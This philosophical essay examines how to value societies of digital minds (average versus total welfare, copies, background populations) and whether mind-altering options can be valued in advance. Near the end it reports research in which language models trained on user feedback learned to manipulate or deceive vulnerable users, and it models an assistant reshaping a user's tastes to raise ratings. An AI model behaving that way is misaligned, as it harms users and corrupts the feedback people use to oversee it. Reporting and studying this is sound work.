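Charles Taylor rejects welfarism. His essay *Irreducibly Social Goods* separates two kinds of thing that benefit many people at once. A dam protects a whole valley, but each farmer's dry field is a benefit we can describe without mentioning the other farmers. A language or culture is different because what a person can think, say or care about depends on meanings that no individual holds alone. Some goods, such as a habit of frank and equal dealing between citizens, also exist only while people share an understanding of them. Taylor thinks these goods belong to the common way of life and aren't a sum of benefits to individuals.

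Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), counts a good as collective if nobody could control how its benefits are distributed. Living in a tolerant society is such a good because nobody could ration it, whereas someone could in principle meter and sell clean air. Raz is less opposed to welfarism than Taylor is, since he thinks that anything good is good because of what it contributes to human life.

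A welfarist can answer both of them by asking what a culture would be worth if nobody's life went better for it. If the answer is nothing, the culture's value is already counted in the welfare of its members. I find this persuasive about why culture matters, but it doesn't let us judge lives one at a time. A mind that expects deletion next week might be wretched in a society that regards deletion as death, and contented in one that regards it much as we regard sleep. To value that mind's life, someone would first have to understand the beliefs its society shares.

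### Lives that count for less because of other lives

Some philosophers keep welfarism and give up separability because they doubt that the billionth happy life adds as much as the first. In 1983 Thomas Hurka proposed a *variable value* view. Tarsney and Thomas write the simplest version as average welfare multiplied by g(n), where n is the size of the population and g levels off as n grows. Suppose that g(n) = 1,000n/(1,000 + n) and everyone's welfare is 10. A society of 100 is worth 909, one of a million is worth 9,990, and adding a second million people increases the value by only 5.

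Valuing variety also conflicts with welfarism, since two societies with the same welfare levels can differ in variety. Suppose the first mind of a kind counts in full, and each further exact copy counts half as much as the one before. A thousand copies with a welfare of 10 are then worth just under 20, whereas a thousand different people with the same welfare are worth 10,000. This rule is still additive over kinds of mind, so the society's value can still be decomposed, but only by someone who can tell when two minds are of the same kind. A copy that has spent a year on its own is no longer an exact copy, and the rule does not specify how much difference a year makes.

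Grill (2023) says in *The Sum of Averages* that, to many people, the number of future people doesn't seem important as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. He thinks average welfare captures how well a population is doing collectively, and that total welfare can't, because it can be huge even if everyone's life is barely worth living.

### The ancient Egyptians

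If what matters is average welfare, whether a new life makes the world better depends on the welfare of everyone who has ever lived. Suppose a child would have a welfare of 6. If the average of all other lives is 5, having the child improves the world. But if archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians were so numerous and happy that the average is really 7, having the child makes the world worse. It seems absurd that an engineer deciding whether to run a happy digital mind should need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney and colleagues trace this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Parfit.

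Judging a society by its average welfare also has the awkward consequence that adding a life worse than nothing can be better than adding lives worth living. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5.

Grill replies to the Egyptology objection by averaging welfare over the people born in each period, such as a year, and then adding up the averages. Ancient Egyptians then have no effect on the value of a child born today. Tarsney and colleagues think this avoids the original example but not the underlying problem. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to take account of Egyptians she could never have heard of, because they were her contemporaries. If animals count, parents might have reason to avoid having a happy child in a year when cicadas hatch, because the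 child would raise the average more in a smaller group.

They also found that Grill's rule can favour a change that harms everybody. Suppose two people with welfares of 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one person with 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare falls by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The rule therefore ranks the second outcome higher, even though all three people are worse off.

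Tarsney and colleagues concede that a different reply has some force. Someone can care only about inequality between people who trade with one another or share a political community. Facts about unaffected people then matter, but only if the newcomer would be connected to those people in one of these ways. It isn't absurd to hesitate before creating a digital mind that would be much worse off than its neighbours.

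Grill also accepts that the worth of a living person's welfare shouldn't depend on how many others there are, but he is less sure about future people. If we set up a trust fund for someone born in 2207 and then learn that there will be twice as many people at that time as we thought, he doesn't find it implausible that the benefit is worth half as much, though I doubt that many beneficiaries would agree.

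*Utilitarianism* (2026), an essay that rejects total utilitarianism, points out that in practice people still normally compare populations by averages. This is weak evidence about value, because an official who reports income per head usually wants to know how residents are doing, not whether the world would be better with more of them.

### What a large background population does

Tarsney and Thomas use the Egyptians to make a different point. If there are a vast number of lives that our choices cannot affect, the average rule and several other non-separable rules start to give the same verdicts as additive ones.

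The reason is simple for the average. Let Z be the background population, with average welfare c, and let X be the people whose existence or welfare depends on our choice. Adding X to Z changes the average by

(total welfare of X − c × size of X) / (size of X + size of Z)

The numerator is the critical-level value of X, with c as the critical level. When Z is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the numerators.

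Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them at 1 and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If no one else exists, an average utilitarian should always raise the existing people, because creating others can never push the average above 1.5. But if there are also 10¹³ background lives, unaffected by our choice, with an average welfare of 0, and we could create 100 billion new people, then raising everyone to 2 lifts the overall average to about 0.002, while creating the new people lifts it to about 0.016. The average utilitarian then agrees with the total utilitarian that we should create the new people.

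The same thing happens to rules that penalise inequality, except that they turn into forms of prioritarianism. Under the third rule in the table, suppose half of a vast background population has a welfare of 0 and half has 10. Raising the welfare of a mind that is already above 10 widens its gap with everyone, so each extra unit counts as 0.2. For a mind below 0, each extra unit narrows every gap and counts as 1.8. Both figures stay fixed as long as the background does, so the rule behaves additively. A digital mind's extraordinary bliss would then add value at a fifth of the usual rate.

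Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the background population includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. They then calculate how much welfare an average utilitarian should give up to lower the risk of losing a future of 10¹⁷ people. If average welfare is 1 now and would be 2 in that future, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth about two billionths of a unit per person with no background population. It is worth about four millionths with 10¹³ background lives, and about 0.02 with 10²⁰, the same as on the additive view.

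The agreement has limits, and some of them matter a great deal for digital minds:

- How large the background has to be depends on the options. Bostrom has estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, and past animals are negligible beside that. With 10²⁰ background lives at 0 and digital minds at 2, going from 10²⁴ digital minds to 10²⁵ raises the average by only 0.0002. Only a universe full of other civilisations would restore the agreement, and Tarsney and Thomas call that possibility speculative.
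- The critical level comes from the background, so the Egyptians are still there, along with the fish. If most wild animals have bad lives, the level is slightly negative, and creating a slightly miserable digital mind could count as an improvement.
- One rule that gives less weight to people the higher they rank in welfare doesn't become additive at all. It can imply that adding a single excellent life, just below the best in the background, does harm that no number of even better lives could make up for.
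- The formalism records only how many individuals have each level of welfare. It can't represent variety, copying or a shared culture, so the theorems do nothing to reconcile Taylor, or anyone who values variety, with an additive rule.

A defender of averages could also count only lives in the part of the universe our choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who share this view can then work against each other. The first can create a mind with welfare 0 that will be gone before the second chooses, or a mind at −1 that will still be there. The second will then create either three minds at 5 or one at 6. If the first creates the mind at 0, the second won't count it and will create the one at 6, which gives a higher average. The first, who counts either mind, prefers the three at 5, and gets them by creating the mind at −1. The second must then include that mind in the average,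 which makes three minds at 5 better than one at 6. Both would have preferred the mind at 0 followed by the three at 5.

An average utilitarian is open to manipulation too. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who create an astronomical number of creatures with welfare near zero, which makes average utilitarians on Earth act as if they were total utilitarians. Manipulators on Earth could do the same if digital minds took few resources to create.

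### Copies, speed and the compromise

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*. They list nine ways in which digital minds might become one, and some of these can be defended without any view about societies. For example, a mind that runs a thousand times faster may fit a thousand years of experience into one. If it does, and those years are good, we can tell that the mind has gained by judging that single life. Shulman and Bostrom note that this gain can go to a mind that already exists, so it counts even for people who think we have no reason to create new happy beings.

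If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Whether that makes it 120 times as valuable depends on how the value of individual lives combines into the value of a society. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper confuses how much each individual benefits with how many individuals there are, by defining super-beneficiaries as individuals and then citing how many of them there will be. The objection seems right to me, because judgments of single lives can support claims about how much an individual benefits, but not claims about the value of having more individuals.

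When minds are replaced rapidly, a society's value can depend heavily on the rule for combining their welfare. Suppose a good week adds 1 to a mind's lifetime welfare. An operator can run one mind for a year of good weeks, or delete the mind each week and start a new one. The weeks may feel exactly alike in both cases. Total welfare is 52 either way, but average welfare is 52 in the first case and 1 in the second. With a critical level of 5, the first case is worth 47 and the second −208.

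Counting copies also requires deciding which of them are distinct people. Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Suppose ten humans with a welfare of 5 each live beside a thousand simultaneous runs of one program, each with a welfare of 10. Total welfare is 10,050 however we count people. Average welfare is about 10 if each run is a person, but about 914 if all the runs are one person with a welfare of 10,000. An average utilitarian therefore has to decide whether the runs are separate people before evaluating this society, but a total utilitarian doesn't.

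*Person-affecting utilitarianism* also points out that an additive formula doesn't specify what is being added, which could be goodness for people or goodness regardless of people. Critics have long objected that total utilitarians treat people as containers for welfare. A copied mind comes close to being just another container, so the distinction bears directly on whether total utilitarianism's indifference to identity is a strength or its central flaw.

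The rules mostly agree on one choice, though. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. For a total utilitarian, the mixed policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, they think it could be over 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The mixed policy also does well by the other rules in the table, because humans would be too small a share of the population to change the average or the typical gap much. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because a small minority barely affects the typical gap however badly off it is, and someone who cares about relations between neighbours would want to know more.

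### Whether an exact copy adds anything

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences (Duplication) or one (Unification), and he argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

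The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would already exist. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state found nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff. In *One self* (1990), Zuboff imagines you and a duplicate exchanging your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. He concludes that the same person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that the story is consistent with Duplication, since there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever body we say has moved.

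Bostrom's arguments seem strong to me, but they have limited bearing on a society of copies, because Unification concerns minds in identical states. Two copies who are friends hear different halves of every conversation, so their experiences differ within seconds, and Zuboff's allies and opponents could agree that there are two streams of experience. The question of whether there is one stream or several arises only for minds that run in lockstep in identical virtual worlds.

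Someone who accepts that there are two streams of experience can still hold that every extra pain is as bad as the last but that repeated joys count for less. Bostrom's example of copying a brain in pain is no objection to this position. His example of an infinite universe is, because if every joy already exists somewhere, no joy we create would be new and the discount would apply to all of them. The defender of variety can reply by discounting only copies within the same society, much as a relational egalitarian ignores inequality between us and the ancient Egyptians. That is reasonable, but it changes the reason for the discount from the universe containing one more of the same to what it is like for a society to be full of people who are the same.

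### What would settle the dispute

Some of the missing information is factual. *Digital Minds* treats a population explosion of conscious software as a serious possibility but expresses high uncertainty about whether the designs that produce consciousness will have commercial value. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether the benefit of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts or how long it feels. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem, along with whether consciousness comes in degrees. With answers to these questions, we would know the welfare levels of a society's members, but not how to combine them into a value for the society.

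People's judgments can test whether a society's value depends only on its members' welfare. Researchers could ask people to compare a society of a thousand different people with a society of a thousand copies of one person, stipulating that everyone in both has the same welfare. Someone who thinks only welfare matters should be indifferent. If people prefer the first society, the researchers could ask again with the copies living in separate galaxies. If the preference vanished, that would suggest people care about relations between neighbours, but if it persisted, they may value variety for its own sake. The main difficulty is that people may not believe that welfare is equal, and may picture the copies as bored.

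Testing separability requires a different experiment. All participants would decide whether to create the same group of digital minds, but some would read that an unaffected population is large and happy, others that it is large and miserable, and others that it doesn't exist. With 400 participants per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a shift of 10 points would be easy to see. Researchers could also vary whether the unaffected population lives next door or in the distant past.

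Temkin's view also predicts that the comparison between A and A+ can depend on whether B is available. To test this, some participants would compare only A and A+, while others would also see B. If the verdict on A and A+ changes when B is available, and people stand by the change after someone points it out to them, it is a mistake to look for a list of values for whole societies.

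## Whether options that alter the evaluator's mind can be valued from familiar experience

Every rule for combining the welfare of a society's members needs a figure for how good each life is, and nobody has that figure for a mind changed far beyond ordinary human experience. Suppose a company offers people an implant that lets them sense magnetic fields and, over a few years, makes them care more about magnetic patterns than about food or family. People considering the offer can't imagine life with the implant very well, and they would judge that life by different standards once they had it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that many ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a first child, raise the same two problems.

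### Paul's argument

Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, begins by imagining that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You have toured castles in Romania and talked to his minions, who all love their lives. A friend who accepted the offer says that drinking blood seemed disgusting to him at first, that only vampires can understand the value of being one, and that you will be very happy. You know as much as any human can, but you still don't know what being a vampire is like.

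Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what it is like and they could not have learned this any other way. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences or sense of who they are, and a transformative experience does both.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, applies this to people who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them:

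1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
2. For people who decide in this way, the value of having a child depends mainly on what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have their own child before they have one.
4. So they can't give that outcome even a rough value.
5. So they can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, or to remain childless.

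Paul supports the third step with the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. However much she reads about colour, she learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees it. Before that, she also doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position, because no other experience is close enough to seeing and holding one's own newborn.

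The fourth step is meant to hold even for decision rules designed for ignorance. Suppose a visitor to Australia can have toast with marmalade, worth 5, or with Vegemite, a salty spread unlike anything they have tasted. Paul says that listing the outcomes as "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't help, because the visitor doesn't know how intense either would be. She is right about rules that average outcomes. If Vegemite is equally likely to be delicious or worth 0, its average is 3 if "delicious" means 6 and 30 if it means 60. But a cautious visitor who picks the option with the least bad worst outcome only needs to know that disgusting Vegemite is worse than marmalade. Paul's claim that no such rule can apply seems too strong here, though few people could as easily rank the worst kind of parenthood against the worst kind of childlessness.

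Prospective parents know many features of parenthood, including the expense and the lost sleep. Paul answers that the unknown feature may be so good or so bad that it outweighs the known ones. In an additive model, the missing term could be larger than all the others together. She doesn't conclude that people are wrong to have children. They could do so for moral reasons, for example, just as a tourist could reasonably try Vegemite for a large enough payment.

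Her main cases combine two difficulties that can occur separately:

| | Values stay the same | Values change |
|---|---|---|
| Person knows what it will be like | Another hike in a familiar desert | A socialist inherits a fortune |
| Person doesn't know | First taste of Vegemite | First child, becoming a vampire |

Parfit describes a young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He presumably knows quite well what wealth is like, so imagining it better would not solve his problem.

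### Building an experience from familiar ones

The best-known case for valuing an unknown experience through known ones is David Hume's missing shade of blue. Hume thought that people get all their simple ideas from experience, but in 1739 he allowed an exception. If a man has seen every shade of blue but one, and the others are laid out from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap, and Hume thought he could fill it from imagination. This is interpolation, because the shades have an order and the man knows the neighbours on both sides. If he rates one neighbour at 6 and the other at 7, 6.5 is a sensible guess for the missing shade, unless his taste changes abruptly between them.

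In ordinary choices, people can often value an unfamiliar option from familiar experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Zimmerman and Ullman model a person who predicts the taste of an unfamiliar yellow grape from red and green ones. Someone who has never eaten grapes can predict it from other fruit, but with less certainty.

Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, thinks that people can imagine experiences Paul considers inaccessible by adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences they have had, a process she calls imaginative scaffolding. A person who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can imagine a trail to an oasis. Someone who has loved parents, friends and a dog can perhaps imagine romantic love in the same way, and then a parent's love for a child. Parenthood lasts for years and has many parts,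 so people can imagine one part at a time.

Kind also doubts that anyone can say which experiences are of a fundamentally new kind. Climbers say that Everest changed their lives, but an experienced climber has already climbed dangerous mountains with ice axes and oxygen. If climbing Everest is a new kind of experience for that climber, tasting one particular strawberry could be one too.

Most people fail to imagine parental love, but Kind thinks this is weak evidence that it can't be imagined, because imagining is a skill and few people practise it. She compares it to contortion. She once watched a man of 5 feet 8 inches fold himself into a glass box less than two feet long, and could hardly believe it even as she watched. The designer Temple Grandin tests cattle-handling equipment in her imagination, and the equipment has worked as she predicted even when experienced handlers doubted it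 would.

Grandin's success is good evidence that imagination can predict how equipment and cattle behave, since anyone can check whether the equipment works. It is weaker evidence that imagination can predict feelings. Kind's only evidence for that comes from a few members of her audiences, who said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children and had got it roughly right. But they were recalling their predictions after becoming parents, when their memories and values might have changed.

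### Where the steps end

How well scaffolding works depends on what the new experience has in common with familiar ones. A trained musician can read the notes of an unfamiliar chord and imagine its sound, because the chord is a new combination of familiar notes. The missing shade lies between familiar shades. Imagining bliss far beyond any human pleasure would require extrapolating from familiar pleasures. A magnetic sense may have no familiar elements to add to or modify.

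The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested a way around this last obstacle. Untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound, and colour may likewise have an internal structure that nobody has noticed. If it does, Mary might be able to imagine red by combining elements of what she has already experienced. Kind says that this involves "a lot of 'ifs'" and that Mary may be unable to imagine red even in principle. She considers this a minor exception because everyday decisions are rarely like Mary's, but it could be the central case for options that alter the evaluator's mind.

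Someone can imagine the wrong thing even when the elements are familiar. Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1974 that a person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat. Similarly, a person who tries to imagine a society of altered minds may picture ordinary humans in odd surroundings and value that instead.

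A new sense might also change the feelings that accompany it. Paul says that even if Mary somehow knew she would feel joy on seeing red, she wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. If Paul is right, some of the experience's value could come from how joy and redness interact, which Mary can't estimate from the joys she has known.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone some idea of what parenthood would be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may then have had the transformative experience earlier, so having a child would not have been transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it means that whether the problem arises depends on what the person has already experienced, which is another form of coverage, and can't be told from the name of an experience,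 such as "having a child".

### Learning from those who know

People who can't imagine an experience may still be able to learn how good it is. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that we can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience. Their example is a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look, even if you have no idea what you will see.

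Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, explains how such estimates could be tailored to one person. What an experience is like for someone depends on what that person is like and on facts about the experience that outsiders can know. Research can supply *linking principles*, which connect these facts to whether the person will find the experience good or bad. For example, Vegemite is very salty, and "supertasters", who have unusually sensitive tongues, tend to dislike strong flavours, so a supertaster can predict that they won't like Vegemite. Similarly, depression in parents is associated with emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and parents of such children report more stress and lower well-being. Someone who is depressed therefore has a reason to expect that parenthood would go badly for them at present.

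Sharadin thinks that changes in values can be predictable too, since selfish people who adopt a puppy may become less selfish but don't become saints. He grants Paul that the unknown part of parenthood outweighs everything else, but replies that a person then needs to know only whether that part is good or bad. This works for a yes-or-no decision but not for choosing between two good options, such as two ways of altering a mind, because that also requires knowing how good each one is.

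Paul has two objections to relying on other people's experience. First, the evidence about parenthood is mixed and often unflattering. She cites survey research in which no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, though another study found greater life satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Second, a person who follows the averages has to ignore their own feelings. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, should give up the idea solely because of statistics. This second objection is about choosing a life of one's own, so it has much less force for someone asking how good a life would be for a mind they might create.

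Averages can also mislead. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of the women in a group who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding birth miraculous. With parenthood, people may not even know which of their traits affect how they would find it.

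No averages exist for the first mind of its kind. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) replies to Paul that you can learn from other people's experiences because "People are similar to each other in many ways", and that parents deciding about a second child already have their own experience to draw on. Both points are sensible for parents, but nobody resembles the first person with a magnetic sense in the respect that matters. Researchers could use a broader group, such as deaf people who have gained hearing through implants, but they would have to assume that the two changes affect people similarly. Sharadin's linking principles have the same limit because people discover them by studying cases.

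The second mind of a kind to face an alteration can ask the first what it was like. Paul allows that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you what value to put on having one, you could use that value in your decision, but she dismisses the idea as science fiction. It would be practical for software minds that operators can copy. The operator could alter one copy, ask it how it liked its new life, and tell the original, though this might be cruel if the altered copy suffered. However, the answer would come from a mind whose values the operator had changed. Paul raises a similar worry about Dracula's minions, who are happy, but whose desires his kiss may have twisted.

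### Weighing the selves before and after

Even a person who knew exactly what the implant would be like would have to decide whose values to judge it by. The philosopher Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book he wrote after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, suggests that a person should act as a collective of past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a utility to an outcome, and the person maximises a weighted average:

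U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

The weights add up to 1. This is an additive rule in which selves take the place of attributes.

Suppose only two selves matter, one before the decision and one after. Today you rate life without the implant at 6 and life with it at 2. If you refuse the implant, you will still rate your life at 6, but if you accept it, you will rate your life at 10.

| Weight on present self | Weight on later self | Refuse | Accept | Better choice |
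|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 5.2 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | Accept |

Two people could agree about every fact, including both ratings of life with the implant, and still make opposite choices because one gives the present self a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Learning more about the implant wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the weights aren't a feature of the implant.

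Weights could come from the option itself, for instance from how long each self lasts, but weighting by duration is also a judgment that a person could reject. If you have 10 years before the change and 40 after it, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and accepting scores 8.4. Duration becomes ambiguous if the altered mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, since weighting by felt time rather than calendar time would give the present self almost no weight.

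When people save for retirement, they weigh their future selves against their present ones. A defender of familiar goods could try to learn the weights from such choices, but the retired self usually cares about much the same things as the younger one. The choices therefore don't show how the weight should change when the later self cares about something else entirely.

Pettigrew handles uncertainty about future values by using evidence about how other people's values changed. Suppose 80 per cent of people with the implant rate their lives at 10 and the rest rate them at −10. The later self's expected rating is 6. With a weight of 0.4 on the present self, accepting scores 4.4, which is worse than refusing. Again, nobody can have such percentages before the first few people have had the implant.

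The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Paul. The formula treats your future selves like other people whose interests you have to balance, but the difficulty was that you will be one of them. It also assumes that the selves rate their lives on the same scale. If the later self's 10 corresponds to only 5 on your present scale, accepting never scores more than 5, and you should refuse however the selves are weighted. Pettigrew offers a way to match the scales. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult even between human lives.

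A further problem is that a change can produce its own approval. Behavioural economists often defend nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, on the grounds that the people nudged approve afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a nudge can change someone's values so that they approve only because of the nudge. Pettigrew accepts this objection to the test of later approval and proposes an alternative based on his weighted average. But the average has a similar weakness. If the company could make the altered self rate its life at 100, accepting would score 41.2 even with a weight of 0.6 on the present self. Preventing this requires limiting the scale or giving less weight to selves that someone else has designed.

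### Alternatives to weighting

Krister Bykvist had discussed the problem in 2006, using the example of someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. He argued that what matters is how you would feel about a life while leading it, and that how you would have felt about it if you had never led it is irrelevant. Suppose you would rate your married life at 4 when married and your single life at 3 when single. On his view you should marry, even though once married you would rate being single higher than 4. In the implant example, the comparison is between 6 and 10, so you should accept. This view needs no weights, but it gives even less protection against engineered contentment than Pettigrew's, because your present objection doesn't count at all.

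Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), doubts that people usually acquire new values through a single decision. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet see why the music is valuable but knows that their present reasons, such as getting a good grade, fall short of the real one. Over months, they act on a partial grasp of the music's value and come to understand it better. Applied to the implant, Callard's view favours a series of small changes, which the person can stop, over one large change. Small changes also give the person some evidence along the way, since each stage is close to one they already know.

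As the encyclopedia points out, a couple may end up with lives neither could have imagined, even though no single step in their long relationship seemed transformative. Similarly, a company could lead someone to the same altered state in a hundred small steps, each of which the person approves because of the previous one. Their approval of every step doesn't show that they would have approved of the result at the start.

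Some philosophers think that a drastic enough change replaces a person. The young Russian told his wife that if he lost his ideals, she should think he had ceased to exist. Someone who shares his attitude wouldn't regard the later self's happiness as a benefit to them, so it wouldn't give them a self-interested reason to accept the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Molouki, Chen and colleagues (2020) in which people took moral character and personality to be most central to who someone is, and regarded changes for the worse as more drastic than changes for the better. These results suggest that most people would see a new sense as a smaller threat to the self than a change in moral character. But the research is about how people think of identity, so it doesn't show how good the altered life would be.

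### Systems that learn from values they can change

The same question arises for AI systems that learn from people's reactions and can influence what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. In their model, the function can change over time, and the AI's own actions can change it, whereas ordinary methods assume that it stays fixed.

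Suppose an assistant can either leave a user's tastes alone or spend a week changing them. If it leaves them alone, the user will rate each of the next ten weeks at 6. If it changes them, the user will rate the first week at 2 and the following nine at 10.

| Whose ratings count | Leave tastes alone | Change tastes |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ratings at the time | 60 | 92 |
| The user's original ratings | 60 | 20 |

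The second row assumes that the user would also rate each of the nine later weeks at 2 by their original standards. An assistant that maximises ratings as they come in will change the user's tastes, while one that maximises ratings by the original standards will never help the user to develop. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the AI should aim for and found that each either encouraged influence that people wouldn't want or was too averse to risk. That fits the implant example, where even accurate predictions don't determine the weights.

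Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive vulnerable users, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. The experiment shows that approval is a poor measure of value when the system seeking it can affect the person giving it. Because the users were simulated and the conversations short, it doesn't show that AI systems change real people's deepest values.

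### Testing advance valuations

Existing studies only partly test Paul's claims. The surveys of parents compare groups, so they don't show how well individuals predicted their own lives. Zimmerman and Ullman's work on unfamiliar options supports the idea that people can make informed choices about a new fruit, but a new fruit resembles fruits they already know. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, by Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, offers a computational framework for formalising epistemically transformative experiences, which could help researchers specify what counts as a new kind of experience before testing predictions about it.

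Cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a form of hearing, would allow a better test. Before the operation, researchers could ask patients to imagine their lives a year later and predict how they would rate them. The researchers would also record the average rating among earlier recipients and a prediction from linking principles, then compare all three predictions with the patients' actual ratings a year later. If Paul is right, adding the imagined ratings to the other two predictions should not improve accuracy. With 100 participants, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so the study could detect a correlation of 0.3 between imagined and actual ratings. If Kind is right, patients who had practised imagining hearing in small steps should predict better than those who hadn't.

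This test would still let people learn from earlier recipients. To test predictions about the first mind of a kind, researchers would need several new kinds of experience, perhaps from devices that feed magnetic, infrared or ultrasonic signals to the brain. They would publish predictions for each device before anyone had used it. The relevant sample size is the number of devices, because a thousand users of one device would show only whether people had predicted that experience correctly. Even twenty devices would be a small sample, and the study would be very expensive. Accurate predictions would support the view that familiar experience is enough, at least for changes of about that size.

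A reversible device could also help to distinguish ignorance from a difference in values. People would rate life with the device before using it, while using it, and several months after researchers switched it off. Suppose someone's ratings are 2, 10 and 9. If their other preferences have returned to what they were, the first rating was probably a mistake about what the experience would be like, which better information could have corrected. If the ratings are 2, 10 and 2, and the person remembers the experience clearly, they understood it and still disagree with their altered self. More evidence about the device could not then settle which rating the next person should use.
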